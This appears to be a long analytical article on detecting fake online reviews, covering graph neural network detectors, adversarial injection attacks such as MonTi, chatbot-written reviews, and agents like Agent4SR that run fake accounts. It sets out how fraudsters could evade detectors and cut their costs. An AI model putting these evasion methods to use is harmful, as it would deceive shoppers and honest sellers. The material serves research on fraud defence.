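Dou and colleagues also cite the link figures as evidence that fraudsters disguise themselves. They interpret high agreement between neighbours' labels as failed camouflage, and the 5% agreement under two of the Yelp relations as successful camouflage.

However, the researchers drew those links, not the fraudsters, so anyone who gives a café five stars is linked to every genuine five-star review of that café, even if they aren't trying to evade detection.

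Fake reviews are also only 14.5% of the data, so if links were random, about 14.5% of a fake review's neighbours would be fake. The reported figure is lower, at 5%, but restaurant popularity could explain the difference. A restaurant with ten times as many reviews has about a hundred times as many links, so busy restaurants account for most of the links in the graph. Luca and Zervas found more filtered reviews at restaurants with few reviews, which suggests that filtered reviews are rarer at busy ones. For example, if Yelp filtered ten of a restaurant's 200 five-star reviews, each of the ten would have 199 neighbours with the same star rating, and nine of those, or 4.5%, would also be filtered.

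The paper also defines the 5% in two different ways. In one passage it is the share of a fake review's neighbours that are also fake. In another, the researchers say they divided by the total number of links. Random links would join two fakes only 2.1% of the time (0.145 × 0.145), so if 5% of all links join two fakes, fakes are linked to one another more than twice as often as chance would predict, which would be a sign of clustering.

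The 90% agreement between reviews by the same author may have little to do with failed camouflage either. The labels are the filtering decisions of Yelp's software, which takes into account who wrote a review and so is likely to filter an author's reviews together.

The evidence of feature camouflage is weaker still. It rests on the high average similarity between linked reviews, but that average covers every link. If links were random, 73% would join two genuine reviews, so the average mostly reflects how similar genuine reviews are to one another. Accounts run by known operators, such as the Google Play workers, provide better evidence of deliberate disguise.

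### Running the old models again

Three later papers reran CARE-GNN and GraphSAGE on the Yelp data: *SCFCRC* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025), and *Multi-Scale Adaptive Neighborhood Awareness Transformer For Graph Fraud Detection* (2026).

| Who ran the models | GraphSAGE (AUC) | CARE-GNN (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
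| Dou and colleagues | 0.540 | 0.757 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.741 | 0.785 |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.846 | 0.824 |
| *Multi-Scale Adaptive Neighborhood Awareness Transformer* | 0.809 | 0.772 |

CARE-GNN's score is fairly stable across papers, but GraphSAGE's ranges from near chance to better than CARE-GNN's. The papers split the data differently, which explains some of the variation, but tuning probably explains more. Dou and colleagues gave every model the same settings, whereas Choi and colleagues searched for good settings for the general-purpose models. Much of CARE-GNN's original lead over GraphSAGE therefore seems to have come from comparing it with a poorly tuned GraphSAGE. Its lead over GCN is better supported, since GCN reached only 0.580 in Choi and colleagues' tests.

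The task may not need a neural network. In *PREF-Gate*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary decision-tree model each review's own features, the average of its neighbours' features, the difference between the two, and the review's number of links. They compared it with CARE-GNN and four newer graph detectors on identical splits of the data. On Yelp, the trees had an average precision of 0.810, compared with about 0.734 for the best graph detector and about 0.145 expected from guessing.

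The gap between a review and its neighbours is useful because it preserves the difference that averaging removes. In the restaurant example, a fake review would differ from the average by 0.64 and a genuine review by 0.16.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding the share of a review's neighbours that the training labels mark as fake. On Yelp and Amazon their selection procedure rejected it every time, though it helped on a set of financial data. They calculated the share without each review's own label or any label outside the training set, because counting a test review's own label would give the detector part of the answer.

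### Separating neighbours instead of discarding them

The highest Yelp scores come from detectors that sort neighbours into groups. GAGA, published in 2023, takes separate averages for neighbours labelled fake, labelled genuine and unlabelled, so those labelled genuine can't dilute those labelled fake.

SCFCRC adds a treatment for each kind of camouflage. To counter feature camouflage, it first spreads the known labels along the links without using the features, which gives every review a provisional label. It then trains a small network to rewrite the features so that reviews with the same label look alike and reviews with different labels look different. To counter relation camouflage, it groups neighbours much as GAGA does and passes the result to four "expert" networks. Three cover different parts of the link structure and one covers everything. A manager network sets each expert's weight,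 and it learns to favour the types of link under which a review most resembles its neighbours.

SCFCRC had an AUC of 0.954 on Yelp, compared with 0.944 for GAGA, and both had 0.963 on Amazon. Removing either of SCFCRC's two treatments lowered its Yelp score by about half a point, which suggests that most of its accuracy comes from the parts it shares with GAGA.

These detectors learn from 40% of the labels, so they can become very good at predicting what Yelp's software would filter. Detectors trained without labels do far worse. *CAMERA* (2026), which combines the graph with the review text, reached an AUC of about 0.62 on Yelp. It attributes the difficulty to fraudsters who hide their intent in ordinary-sounding text. Another possible reason is that many of the filtered reviews are ordinary reviews by honest newcomers, which would leave a detector little to find without Yelp's labels.

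An earlier detector of this kind, TAM, was tested directly on feature camouflage. *Truncated Affinity Maximization* (Qiao and Pang, 2023) starts from the observation that normal items in a graph tend to resemble their neighbours more than abnormal ones do. TAM repeatedly removes links between items that look very different, trains a network to make linked items more alike, and treats the items that still resemble their neighbours least as suspicious.

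To imitate camouflage, Qiao and Pang replaced 10%, 20% and then 30% of the attributes of the abnormal items with the average for normal items. At 30%, TAM's AUC fell from 0.706 to 0.684 on Amazon and from 0.564 to 0.530 on Yelp. They call the method robust, and the falls are small, but on Yelp TAM had started only 0.064 above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and it lost about half of that margin. The disguise was also mild, because it left most attributes unchanged and the altered ones were not chosen to exploit TAM's weaknesses.

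### Groups of reviewers and new products

New products are hard for GNNs because they have few neighbours to learn from. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed for this case. It scores each account or product on how varied its neighbours are and how much the surrounding network repeats the same pattern at different scales. Fraud groups tend to have less varied neighbours and more repetition. The GNN then gives more weight to neighbours with suspicious scores. It also uses the time between reviews, since members of a group may post at about the same time.

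The researchers tested it on about 700,000 Amazon reviews of 35,593 products, divided by how many reviews each product had.

| Reviews per product | New detector, AUC | GCN, AUC | New detector, F-measure | GCN, F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 0.835 | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.730 |
| 50 to 200 | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| More than 200 | 0.945 | 0.915 | 0.872 | 0.879 |

The new detector ranks accounts better than GCN, and its lead in AUC is largest for products with the fewest reviews. The paper also claims that the detector has the highest F-measure at every product size, but GCN's is slightly higher in all three rows of the paper's own results. The paper reports the same results for Amazon overall as for products with more than 200 reviews, so the advertised accuracy of 89.8% appears to apply to established products. Accuracy was 74.5% for products with fewer than 50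 reviews.

The researchers removed every reviewer with fewer than three reviews because they thought fraud groups were less likely to involve such reviewers. That excludes the accounts that fraudsters make for a single job. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers decided which accounts were fake, so it is hard to know what the detector learned to recognise.

Encouragingly, after training on Amazon, the detector had an AUC of 0.858 on Yelp without seeing any Yelp labels, and 0.898 after further training on 5% of them. It did worse on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform where the researchers treated likes and comments on videos as reviews, reaching 0.760 using only the structure of the network.

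### Gangs that add their own neighbours

Choi and colleagues used a program called MonTi to simulate how fraudsters respond to a detector. MonTi carries out a graph injection attack, which adds new items to the graph without changing existing ones. This is more realistic than an attack that changes links anywhere in the graph, because real fraudsters can add reviews but usually can't edit other people's.

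In their threat model, a gang already has fake reviews on the site and wants the detector to classify them as genuine. The gang can see the graph and some of the labels, but not the detector. It trains its own stand-in detector and designs the attack against that, hoping whatever fools the stand-in will fool the real one. The real detector is already trained and doesn't learn from the new items.

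MonTi first picks up to 128 existing items near the gang's fakes that might make useful neighbours. It then generates all the new items at once, with their features and links, so that each can complement the others. Every new item must link to at least one of the gang's fakes. MonTi learns by trying to make the stand-in detector rate those fakes as more genuine than fraudulent.

The researchers used three datasets: Yelp reviews, news articles shared on Twitter, and medical insurance claims. In the Yelp data, they treated fake reviews as a gang's work if the same user wrote them or if they were about the same product in the same month. The average gang had about five fake reviews in the test data, and MonTi could add about 25 reviews and 2,100 links per gang. The table shows the percentage of the gangs' fake Yelp reviews that each detector missed. PC-GNN, a successor to CARE-GNN, also selects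 neighbours by similarity.

| Detector | Before the attack | Attack designed against a GCN | Attack designed against the same type of detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 55.6% | 31.9% |
| PC-GNN | 59.1% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| GAGA | 28.0% | 29.6% | 37.7% |

An attack designed against a simple GCN nearly doubled the number of fakes that CARE-GNN missed, and made PC-GNN miss almost all of them. Oddly, attacks designed against copies of these two detectors did less harm. The detectors' filtering may make it harder for MonTi to learn which additions help the attack.

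GAGA held up much better against the GCN-based attack. It puts the new reviews in the unlabelled group, so they can't dilute the neighbours already labelled fake. But an attacker trained on a copy of GAGA did more damage, so GAGA's resistance depended partly on the attacker not knowing which type of detector was in use.

In the news data, MonTi's attack worked much better for gangs with larger neighbourhoods. It got 59% of the fake articles past CARE-GNN for the gangs with the smallest neighbourhoods and 99% for those with the largest. Against GAGA, the figures were 28% and 56%. Even when the new items were simply given features copied from randomly chosen existing articles, CARE-GNN missed 78% of the fakes, compared with 48% before any attack and 89% with MonTi's own features. The attacks were much weaker on the insurance data, where CARE-GNN's miss rate rose only from 16.4% to 18.6%.

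A platform might not notice such an attack from its overall results. On Yelp, CARE-GNN misclassified about 22.9% of the reviews outside the targeted gangs both before and after the attack, and its errors rose only on those gangs' reviews.

These results probably exaggerate what a gang could do on a real review site. MonTi chooses each new review's links freely, about 83 per review on Yelp, whereas links in the real Yelp graph follow from each review's author, product, date and stars. MonTi can also set each of the 32 features to any value within the range found in the data. Some behavioural features depend on one another or on what other customers do, so many of these combinations may be impossible. A fairer test would let the gang choose only the account, product, date, stars and text of each new review, and then recalculate everything else.

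### Facing an opponent who knows the defence

MonTi's attacker must guess which detector the platform uses. In an adaptive attack, the attacker understands the defence thoroughly and designs around it. *GPromptShield* (2026) explains why published defences for graphs are often weaker under such attacks than their papers reported. Most rely on a property that separates the attacker's links from ordinary ones, such as how alike the linked items are. An attacker who knows the property can search for changes that preserve it.

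CARE-GNN's filter has this weakness. It compares two reviews by a single number, the prediction from step 1. An added review gets past the filter if its prediction is close to that of the fake it protects, but its features must also pull the final verdict towards "genuine". Many combinations of features give the same prediction, so an attacker could look for one that does both. Choi and colleagues did not run this attack, so even the 55.6% may not be the worst case for a given set of added links.

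By this standard, high scores on Yelp or Amazon are weak evidence of how a detector would cope with fraudsters who adapt. SCFCRC and the new-product detector have been tested only on existing data, so their scores measure how well they recognise fraud by people who had never encountered them. CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA have at least been tested against MonTi, and GAGA did best in that test.

*Feature-Context Consistency*, the October 2026 detector mentioned earlier in connection with Yelp's labels, learns only from items assumed to be legitimate and checks whether an item's features fit those of its neighbours. The reasoning is that an attacker can copy an honest account's features but can't control its neighbours'. The detector was tested against several scripted disguises, including an attacker who copies legitimate features, one who links to 50 decoys and one who links to the ten best-connected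 legitimate accounts. On data about Ethereum phishing and banned Reddit users, its AUC was at least 0.96 against these three.

Those figures exclude attackers with access to the detector's internal workings, a case the researchers tested separately. The test of copied features was also easy for the detector in one respect, because it gave the disguised account random surroundings, and the detector looks for surroundings that don't fit. A fake restaurant review gets realistic surroundings as soon as it appears, because the graph links it to reviews by the restaurant's real customers.

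Choi and colleagues suggest two defences against gangs but tested neither. One is to examine how a suspicious item's neighbourhood divides into groups, instead of judging items individually. The other is adversarial training, which means training the detector on simulated attacks, as DETER does.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) tested adversarial training, in which a model practises on attacks, on graphs of financial crime. An ordinary model scored 99% on a measure that combines precision and recall, but fell to 80% under an attack with a budget of 10%. Adversarially trained models kept about 88% under the same attack and still scored nearly 99% on untouched data. Training on attacks with a budget of only 0.5% gave most of the benefit, so the defence may be easy to prepare. However, the training recovered less than half of the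 drop in score, and the results cover only one method of attack.

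## Does automated writing make camouflage cheaper?

Many of the disguises described so far require labour. Some of the Google Play workers didn't review other apps as cover, and others recruited ordinary phone owners, who sometimes wrote careless comments. Software that writes fluent reviews solves both problems, but it doesn't supply an account, a phone or a purchase, so the saving depends on how much of a disguise's cost is writing.

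### A review generator from 2017

Fraudsters could automate their writing before chatbots existed. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) notes that paying a crowd of writers usually makes sense only for large campaigns, and that generating the text by machine is cheaper. Yao and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, had already tested how convincing such text could be. They trained a neural network on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews to predict each character from the ones before it, which took about 72 hours on one graphics card. Another program then swapped some of the food words to suit the target restaurant.

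Automation also lets the fraudster control timing. Hired crowds tend to finish a job quickly, which produces the bursts of reviews that many detectors look for, whereas a program can post its reviews at any rate. But Yao and colleagues tested only the text of reviews they had generated themselves, and left imitating account behaviour to later research.

Researchers generated about 250,000 reviews, the same number that Yelp had filtered for 9,710 restaurants, and mixed them with the 1.8 million that Yelp had not filtered. A classifier trained on Yelp's filtered reviews, using 77 measurements of language, caught 58% of the most convincing machine-written ones. Only 18% of the reviews it flagged were machine-written, compared with 12% for reviews picked at random. A plagiarism checker set to pass 95% of real reviews also passed 96% of the machine-written ones.

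People were also bad at spotting machine-written reviews. Workers on Mechanical Turk read 20 reviews of a restaurant, up to five of them machine-written, and marked any they thought were fake. They caught 16% of the machine-written reviews in the version that fooled them best. In a second survey, workers also rated the usefulness of the reviews they believed were real, giving the machine-written ones an average of 3.15 out of 5 and the genuine ones 3.28.

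The proposed defence trains one model on machine-written reviews and another on real ones, then checks which better predicts the characters of a new review. It relies on slight differences between machine and human writing, which arise because a network of limited size can't learn every detail of its training text. Trained on 120,000 examples of each kind, the defence had an F-measure of 0.98 on the most varied machine-written text, while the 77-measurement classifier trained on the same examples reached only 0.55. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the defence still reached 0.80.

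A fraudster could respond by training a larger network, but doubling the network from 1,024 to 2,048 units raised the training time by 435% and lowered the defence's F-measure by only 2.7%. Yao and colleagues concluded that evasion would be too expensive for all but the best-funded attackers, but they assumed that every fraudster would have to train a model. Companies now publish large trained models that anyone can download, so the developer has already paid the training cost that was supposed to deter the fraudster.

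### Readers and chatbots as judges

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) repeated the human test with a modern language model. They drew 25 reviews of home and kitchen products at random from Amazon and had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 write another 25, with instructions to imitate the style and ratings of real ones. Each of 288 adults living in Britain judged all 50 reviews. Their accuracy was 50.8%, about the same as guessing. They recognised 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the fakes, and they rated their own confidence at 67 on average.

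The researchers gave the same reviews to seven leading models from early 2025, whose accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50.0%. Most of the models called nearly everything real, and together they found only 9% of the fakes. ChatGPT o1 judged the 25 reviews it had written, three times each, and called a review fake in one of the 75 attempts.

The participants tended to distrust praise, so they were more likely to spot fakes with high ratings but also more likely to reject real reviews with high ratings. The fakes averaged 3.9 stars because the researchers copied the usual spread of ratings, whereas a fraudster promoting a product needs mostly five-star reviews. Readers might therefore be more suspicious of a real campaign than of these fakes, but they would be just as suspicious of honest customers who gave five stars.

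Neither the participants nor the models had labelled examples to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show that trained detectors would fail. It also used only 25 fakes, all written by one model.

A minimum review length, one of the 2017 proposals, would have rejected most of the real Amazon reviews in Meng and colleagues' sample. Yao and colleagues found that requiring at least 300 characters raised their defence's F-measure from 0.80 to 0.86, and the average Yelp review in their training data had 483 characters. But 300 characters is roughly 55 words, and only one in ten of the Amazon reviews was longer than 60 words.

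A detector of machine writing can't reliably identify fraud. Meng and colleagues point out that honest customers may use a chatbot to describe a real experience. A site that removed every machine-written review would remove theirs too and keep paid reviews written by people.

### Adding the text to the graph

A detector can allow for honest chatbot users by considering who posted a review, and where, along with the text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings*, treat machine-written text as fraudulent only when controlled accounts post it in a coordinated way. Their detector, FraudSquad, has three main steps:

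1. A small language model turns each review's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that reviews with similar meaning or style get similar lists.
2. The program links the reviews as CARE-GNN does: same author, same product and stars, or same product and month.
3. A graph neural network combines each review's embedding with those of its neighbours, and with any known labels on the neighbours, to predict whether the review is fake.

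To simulate the fraud, the researchers chose 500 Amazon products with low ratings and few reviews, and had three downloadable models write five positive reviews for each. They assigned the fakes, two per account, to existing accounts that had posted normal reviews, and dated each fake within five days of the product's first real review. They added each model's fakes to a separate copy of the data, which held about 87,000 genuine reviews.

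FraudSquad learned from 1% of the labels, about 890 reviews, some 25 of them fake. Its AUC was above 0.999 on all three copies. When it flagged the 3% of reviews it ranked most suspicious, it caught between 96% and 99% of the fakes, and about nine in ten of the flagged reviews were fake.

These fakes were easier to find than a careful fraudster's would be. The average product in the data had about 11 reviews in the whole year, so five in the first five days is a burst, and all five had the same star rating. The detector was also trained and tested on text from the same model. Even a simple network that read only the text had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97, so a program that had seen a few examples could detect writing that fools an untrained reader.

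Results were mixed on posts from real sites. On Yelp hotel reviews labelled by Yelp's filter, FraudSquad's AUC was 0.703, and it caught 38% of the filtered reviews when it flagged the top-scoring 15%. Its AUC was 0.994 on posts from a Chinese question-and-answer site where hired crowds had planted promotional posts in 2015. People wrote the fakes in both sets. The links between posts helped most on these human-written sets, whereas the text contributed more on the machine-written ones.

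Liu and colleagues argue that FraudSquad reduces the incentive to cheat because the model that reads the reviews is smaller than the ones that wrote them, so detection costs less than generation. But a platform must also process the genuine reviews, about 35 for every fake in this data. The comparison also leaves out accounts, which probably cost the fraudster far more than computing.

### Writing by a model the detector has not seen

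A detector that recognises one model's style may miss reviews written by another model. Agrahari, Kumar and Sanasam (2025), in *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, report that detectors trained on reviews from a few models and a few kinds of product generalise poorly. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that new models appear too quickly to collect sample reviews from all of them, and therefore tests its method on reviews by Gemini 2.0 Pro, a model excluded from its training data.

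Yao and colleagues had found a milder version of this problem with a single model. Raising their generator's temperature setting made its text less predictable. A defence trained on varied text also caught predictable text, but one trained on predictable text did poorly on varied text, so a fraudster could evade it by raising the temperature.

One solution is to learn what ordinary reviews look like, without examples of fraud, and flag whatever differs from them. *CAMERA*, the unsupervised detector from the last section, does this with three small networks. One measures how far an item differs from its neighbours in the graph, another how far its text differs from typical text, and the third how far it lies from the average of the whole dataset. A fourth network weights these measures according to the item and its surroundings. On Yelp, for example, it gave more weight to the graph for luxury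 restaurants and to the text for beer gardens.

*CAMERA* needed embeddings from a modern language model to reach its AUC of about 0.62 on Yelp. With simple word counts the AUC was 0.399, which is worse than guessing, because by that measure the reviews Yelp had filtered out looked more ordinary than the rest. *CAMERA* did not simulate these fakes, and its Yelp and Amazon collections date from 2015 and 2013. If Yelp's filter was right about which reviews were fake, people had learned to sound like ordinary customers before language models could do it for them.

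*CAMERA* also assumes that fakes are rare, because it treats whatever is common as normal. Yelp filtered 13% of the reviews in its collection. If automated writing led fraudsters to post many more fakes, the program would learn them as part of normal behaviour, and the problem would be worst for new products with few genuine reviews.

### Agents that run whole accounts

Fraudsters could use a language-model agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, to plan an account's behaviour as well as write its reviews. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) tested detectors against this kind of attack on recommender systems, which suggest products to customers. The attack program, Agent4SR, invents a person with particular tastes, writes 10 to 20 reviews of other products that such a person might buy, and gives the target product the highest rating. This automates the cover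 reviews that some of the Google Play workers had skipped.

TH-GNN, the researchers' detector, links users, reviews and products in one graph. It records the time between linked events and examines the gaps between each user's reviews. The researchers compared it with three older detectors on four public datasets from MovieLens, Amazon and Yelp, adding simulated fake users equal to 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the number of real users. Against Agent4SR, TH-GNN had an average F-measure of 0.825, compared with 0.716 for SemanticShield, which uses only text.

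Timing was the most useful evidence overall. Across the five kinds of attack in the study, removing timing lowered the F-measure from 0.872 to 0.821, while removing the text lowered it to 0.839. This supports the view that posting habits still expose fraud when the writing is flawless. However, the text mattered much more against Agent4SR than against an older attack that produced only ratings. The study left attacks that deliberately disguise their timing to future work.

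There is reason to doubt the figures themselves. MovieLens contains star ratings but no review text, and the paper reports that SemanticShield does no better than chance without text. Yet the paper also reports an F-measure of 0.714 for SemanticShield on MovieLens, almost the same as on the datasets that do have text.

The paper's error rates are also inconsistent with its F-measure. TH-GNN caught about 83% of the Agent4SR accounts and wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine users. With five fake users per 1,000 genuine ones, it would catch about four fakes and flag 44 genuine users, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. That gives an F-measure of about 0.16, but the paper reports 0.806 for TH-GNN against Agent4SR on MovieLens. Even with 50 fakes per 1,000 genuine users, the same error rates give only about 0.61. The published scores would be consistent if the test had about four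 genuine users for every fake, but that is a far higher proportion of fakes than the paper says it added.

The study describes the threat well but is weak evidence that TH-GNN would stop it. It also doesn't show how many review accounts software already runs, because the researchers created all the fake users.

### What software leaves to pay for

In the Google Play interviews, the average review cost $2.16, but two workers quoted $8 and $10 for a review from an account they would use only once. The difference, about $6 to $8, is roughly what an account was worth to them. Even if software did all the work that the $2.16 paid for, including the writing, a review from a single-use account would still cost most of what it did before.

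| What the fraudster needs | Effect of software on the cost |
|---|---|
| Text for the paid reviews | Falls almost to nothing |
| Cover reviews | Fall almost to nothing where no purchase is needed |
| A plan of dates, stars and accounts | Falls almost to nothing |
| Old accounts | Less work to keep active, but the same wait |
| Phones and phone numbers | Little change |
| Purchases to be refunded | No change |
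| Enough fakes to move the average | The number stays the same |

Software saves fraudsters the least money in the refund trade on Amazon, because the seller still has to pay the agent and refund the buyer. It saves more on Google reviews of local businesses, because these need no purchase and so writing and account upkeep make up more of the cost.

Automating cover reviews doesn't help fraudsters evade every detector. In the earlier Fraudar example, a person would need about 33 hours to write the 50 accounts' 1,000 cover reviews at two minutes each, while software could write them almost at once. Either way, the reviews wouldn't lower the group's score of 3.56.

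The fraudster would have to spread the paid reviews over 200 accounts instead of 50 to bring the score down to 1.13. The extra 150 accounts would cost $900 at $6 each, while the 1,000 reviews would earn $2,160 at the average price. Fraudsters who buy accounts in bulk probably pay less, and they can reuse the accounts for later customers. Even so, accounts are the main cost of evading this detector, and better writing does little to make them cheaper.

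A detector that judges each account separately has less protection. In Onder's study of Yelp, analysing the text added little to what behaviour already showed, so perfectly written fake reviews would hardly have weakened detection. But the clearest sign was the number of reviews in an account's busiest fortnight, which a program can limit more reliably than a human worker. EMERAL already plans how many reviews to post and what star ratings to give, and Agent4SR plans what else an account reviews. A fraudster who combined the two could imitate most of a single customer's habits.

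Imitating many unconnected customers with a limited number of accounts is harder than disguising the behaviour of a single account. If 50 accounts have to serve 20 sellers, the accounts will overlap, whether a person or a program chooses the dates and writes the text. Patterns across a group of accounts should therefore remain useful for detection longer than an account's own posting rate or star ratings.

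The known cases suggest that fraudsters have automated the writing first and still get many of their accounts from people. The provider that Singapore's regulator accused allegedly sold AI-written reviews but still paid reviewers, and the Amazon agents who had started using chatbots still relied on real shoppers.

This combination makes recruited reviewers more useful to fraudsters. Recruits already had genuine account histories, ordinary devices and real purchases, and their main weakness was careless or repetitive writing. An agent can fix that by sending each recruit a different, well-written review, without having to run any accounts.

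## What can a platform check that a fraudster cannot easily fake?

A platform can check records that the review page doesn't show, such as which phone an account uses and which other accounts share it. These records are useful because a recruited reviewer who writes well looks like a customer on the page, and usually is one. Researchers have used such records to detect paid reviewers, and have traced groups of accounts to the workers who run them and the sellers who pay.

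### How paid promoters use their phones

*RacketStore* (Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues, 2021) tested whether phone use could expose people who hide paid reviews among ordinary activity. The researchers built an Android app and paid participants to install and keep it. With the owner's consent, the app checked every five seconds which app was on screen and every two minutes which accounts were on the phone. The researchers recruited paid promoters through 16 Facebook groups and ordinary users through Instagram adverts. The app ran on 803 phones, 580 of which belonged to promoters.

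| | Promoters' phones | Ordinary phones |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail accounts (median) | 21 | 2 |
| Gmail accounts (most on one phone) | 163 | 10 |
| Apps installed (average) | 78 | 65 |
| Google Play reviews from the phone's accounts (average) | 209 | 1.9 |
| Wait between installing and reviewing (median) | 5 days | 22 days |

The number of installed apps barely distinguishes fraudsters' phones from ordinary ones, but the accounts and reviews distinguish them clearly. Twenty reviews from 20 accounts look like 20 customers on the public page, but the phone's records show that they came from one device. The evidence from waiting times is less certain, because the ordinary phones had only 35 reviews to measure.

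The researchers trained a classifier to tell apps installed for promotion from apps installed for personal use, and it reached an F-measure of 99.7%. But their labelling rules left out hard cases, such as popular apps that also buy reviews. An app counted as promoted only if workers had advertised it in the Facebook groups and it was installed on at least five promoters' phones and no ordinary phones. A personal app had to have at least 15,000 reviews and be absent from every promoter's phone. About 90% of the examples were promoted apps, so labelling every app as promoted would have given an F-measure of about 95%.

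A second classifier assessed whole phones, using the 178 promoters' phones and 88 ordinary ones with at least two days of data. It detected 94% of the promoters' phones, and 97% of the phones it flagged were promoters'. Promoters also used some apps for themselves on 123 of the 178 phones, so the method can detect promoters even when they mix paid work with everyday use.

Hernandez and colleagues put the share of ordinary phones wrongly flagged at 1.4%, but their precision figure suggests a rate at least twice as high. Even 1.4% would be a problem for an app store. If one phone in 1,000 belonged to a promoter, the classifier would catch about 940 promoters in a million phones and wrongly flag about 14,000 other owners. The sample may also have made the task easier. Most of the promoters were in Pakistan and most of the ordinary users were in India, so some of the differences in phone use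 could be national.

To look ordinary, a promoter with 21 accounts on one phone would need about ten more phones. Promoters would also have to keep apps longer, open them regularly and wait before reviewing. Hernandez and colleagues argue that these changes would cut profits and expose promoters to malware, since some promoted apps carry it, but they didn't test any evasion methods. Most of the Google Play workers in the interview study said they already waited or opened the app before reviewing, and software could open apps for them.

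The method has much less evidence to use when the reviewer is a recruit. Six of the workers the researchers questioned afterwards said they personally owned between one and four Google accounts. Someone who installs a game, plays it for a week and posts one paid review a month would leave records much like any other player's. Phone use also can't show whether someone ate at a restaurant or used a charger.

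The classifier needs to see a phone's accounts and apps, which many owners would not want to share. The researchers suggest that Google run it on the phone and receive only the result. They would treat blocking the classifier as a warning sign if the phone's accounts also posted suspicious reviews. Keeping the data on the phone protects privacy, but it would make a wrong flag hard to challenge because nobody else would have the evidence.

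### From the accounts to the worker

Closing an account costs a fraudster a few dollars, but a fraudster who loses an established profile on a freelancing site loses future work. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2018) describes Dolos, a system that matches groups of Google Play accounts to the freelancers behind them. Freelancing sites hold their workers' bank details, so a match could lead to a real person.

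The researchers studied 161 jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site, that asked for app reviews or installs. Of the 533 workers who bid, 56 won any work, and a core of eight won between 8 and 15 jobs each. Developers often hired several workers for one app, but no two workers had more than four jobs in common. Accounts that belong to one worker should therefore share many apps, and accounts that belong to different workers should share few. Dolos uses this as follows:

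1. It links the reviewers of an app according to how many apps they have both reviewed.
2. It cuts this network in two where the links are weakest. If both halves are more tightly linked than the whole, it cuts each of them again. It stops when a further cut no longer helps, and treats each remaining group as one worker's accounts.
3. It compares the group's reviews of the app with reviews by known workers, using letter frequencies, punctuation, word choice and spelling mistakes. It then names the worker whose writing is closest.

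Twenty-three workers revealed 1,356 of their accounts, and the researchers used another model to assign 1,308 more to the same workers. More than a year later, 2,068 of the 2,664 accounts (78%) were still active. Google had apparently removed all activity from 529 of the others and deleted the remaining 67.

The researchers tested Dolos on 640 apps that these workers had promoted heavily. They grouped the reviews by worker and app, and Dolos matched 1,608 of the 1,690 groups (95%) to the right worker. It identified at least one worker for 97.5% of the apps. However, the model that assigned the extra accounts relied on shared apps, as Dolos does when it groups accounts, so their results were likely to match.

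Attribution also has to be more accurate than detection, because a mistake means blaming the wrong person. On 31% of the apps, more than a tenth of the workers Dolos named were wrong. It always chose from the 23 workers it knew, so a platform using it would attribute a stranger's reviews to whichever known worker wrote most like the stranger. The groups of reviewers it finds can also be innocent. Dolos found at least one group on about 30% of 219 apps that the researchers judged honest, mostly because fans of popular apps tend to review the same ones. It found groups on only 8% of 13,087 apps chosen at random.

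Dolos can detect fraudsters who post slowly and give normal-looking star ratings, since it uses neither posting speed nor ratings. But its last step depends on a person's writing habits, which would disappear if a language model wrote every review. Single-use accounts share no apps, and recruited customers write in their own style and have no freelance profile to match. The same technique could identify honest people who review anonymously, such as a patient writing about a clinic.

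### Finding the seller through shared reviewers

A seller who recruits real customers as reviewers usually finds them in the same groups that other sellers use. In a study of Amazon, He et al. found that these sellers draw on the same limited pool of reviewers, and argue that the overlap is hard to hide.

They linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both, then calculated how well connected each product was. The most useful measurement was the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. For example, if a charger shares reviewers with four other products, those four make six pairs. If five of those pairs also share reviewers, the charger's coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83. Another measurement scores a product higher when its neighbours are themselves well connected. These two measurements alone gave an AUC of 0.879,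 slightly better than the whole set of metadata features.

Sellers have little control over either number because they can't choose what else a recruit reviews. To avoid detection, a seller would need reviewers who work for nobody else. A platform that suspects only new reviewers would miss the recruits, and He and colleagues point out that many fake reviews come from experienced reviewers.

He and colleagues' best model, which used all the available evidence, caught 83% of the products with bought reviews and wrongly flagged 12% of the comparison products. If 500 out of 10,000 products used bought reviews, the model would catch about 416 of them and wrongly flag about 1,130 others. The researchers therefore advise caution about bans. Bans would also give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their competitors. The researchers prefer to move suspected products down the search results,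 which cancels the benefit of cheating.

A competitor could still try to exploit this milder penalty. Refunding 20 recruits for an honest rival's $20 charger would cost about $400 and might link that rival to the network of bought reviews.

The method needs only public data, so outsiders can use it to check a platform's work. Overgoor and colleagues, who developed a similar method, propose that regulators, journalists and consumer groups use it this way. They estimate that nearly a fifth of all five-star Amazon reviews in a 2023 collection belong to a coordinated recruitment structure, a higher share than among verified purchases alone. However, outsiders would also be naming suspicious shoppers, some of whom merely bought the same products.

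### Evidence for a human inspector

A platform can combine shared reviewers with the device and network records that outsiders lack. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, describe a system that does this at JD.com, a Chinese shopping site. When a review needs checking, the system takes three steps:

1. It finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days, giving equal weight to similar meaning and shared words. It also compares photos.
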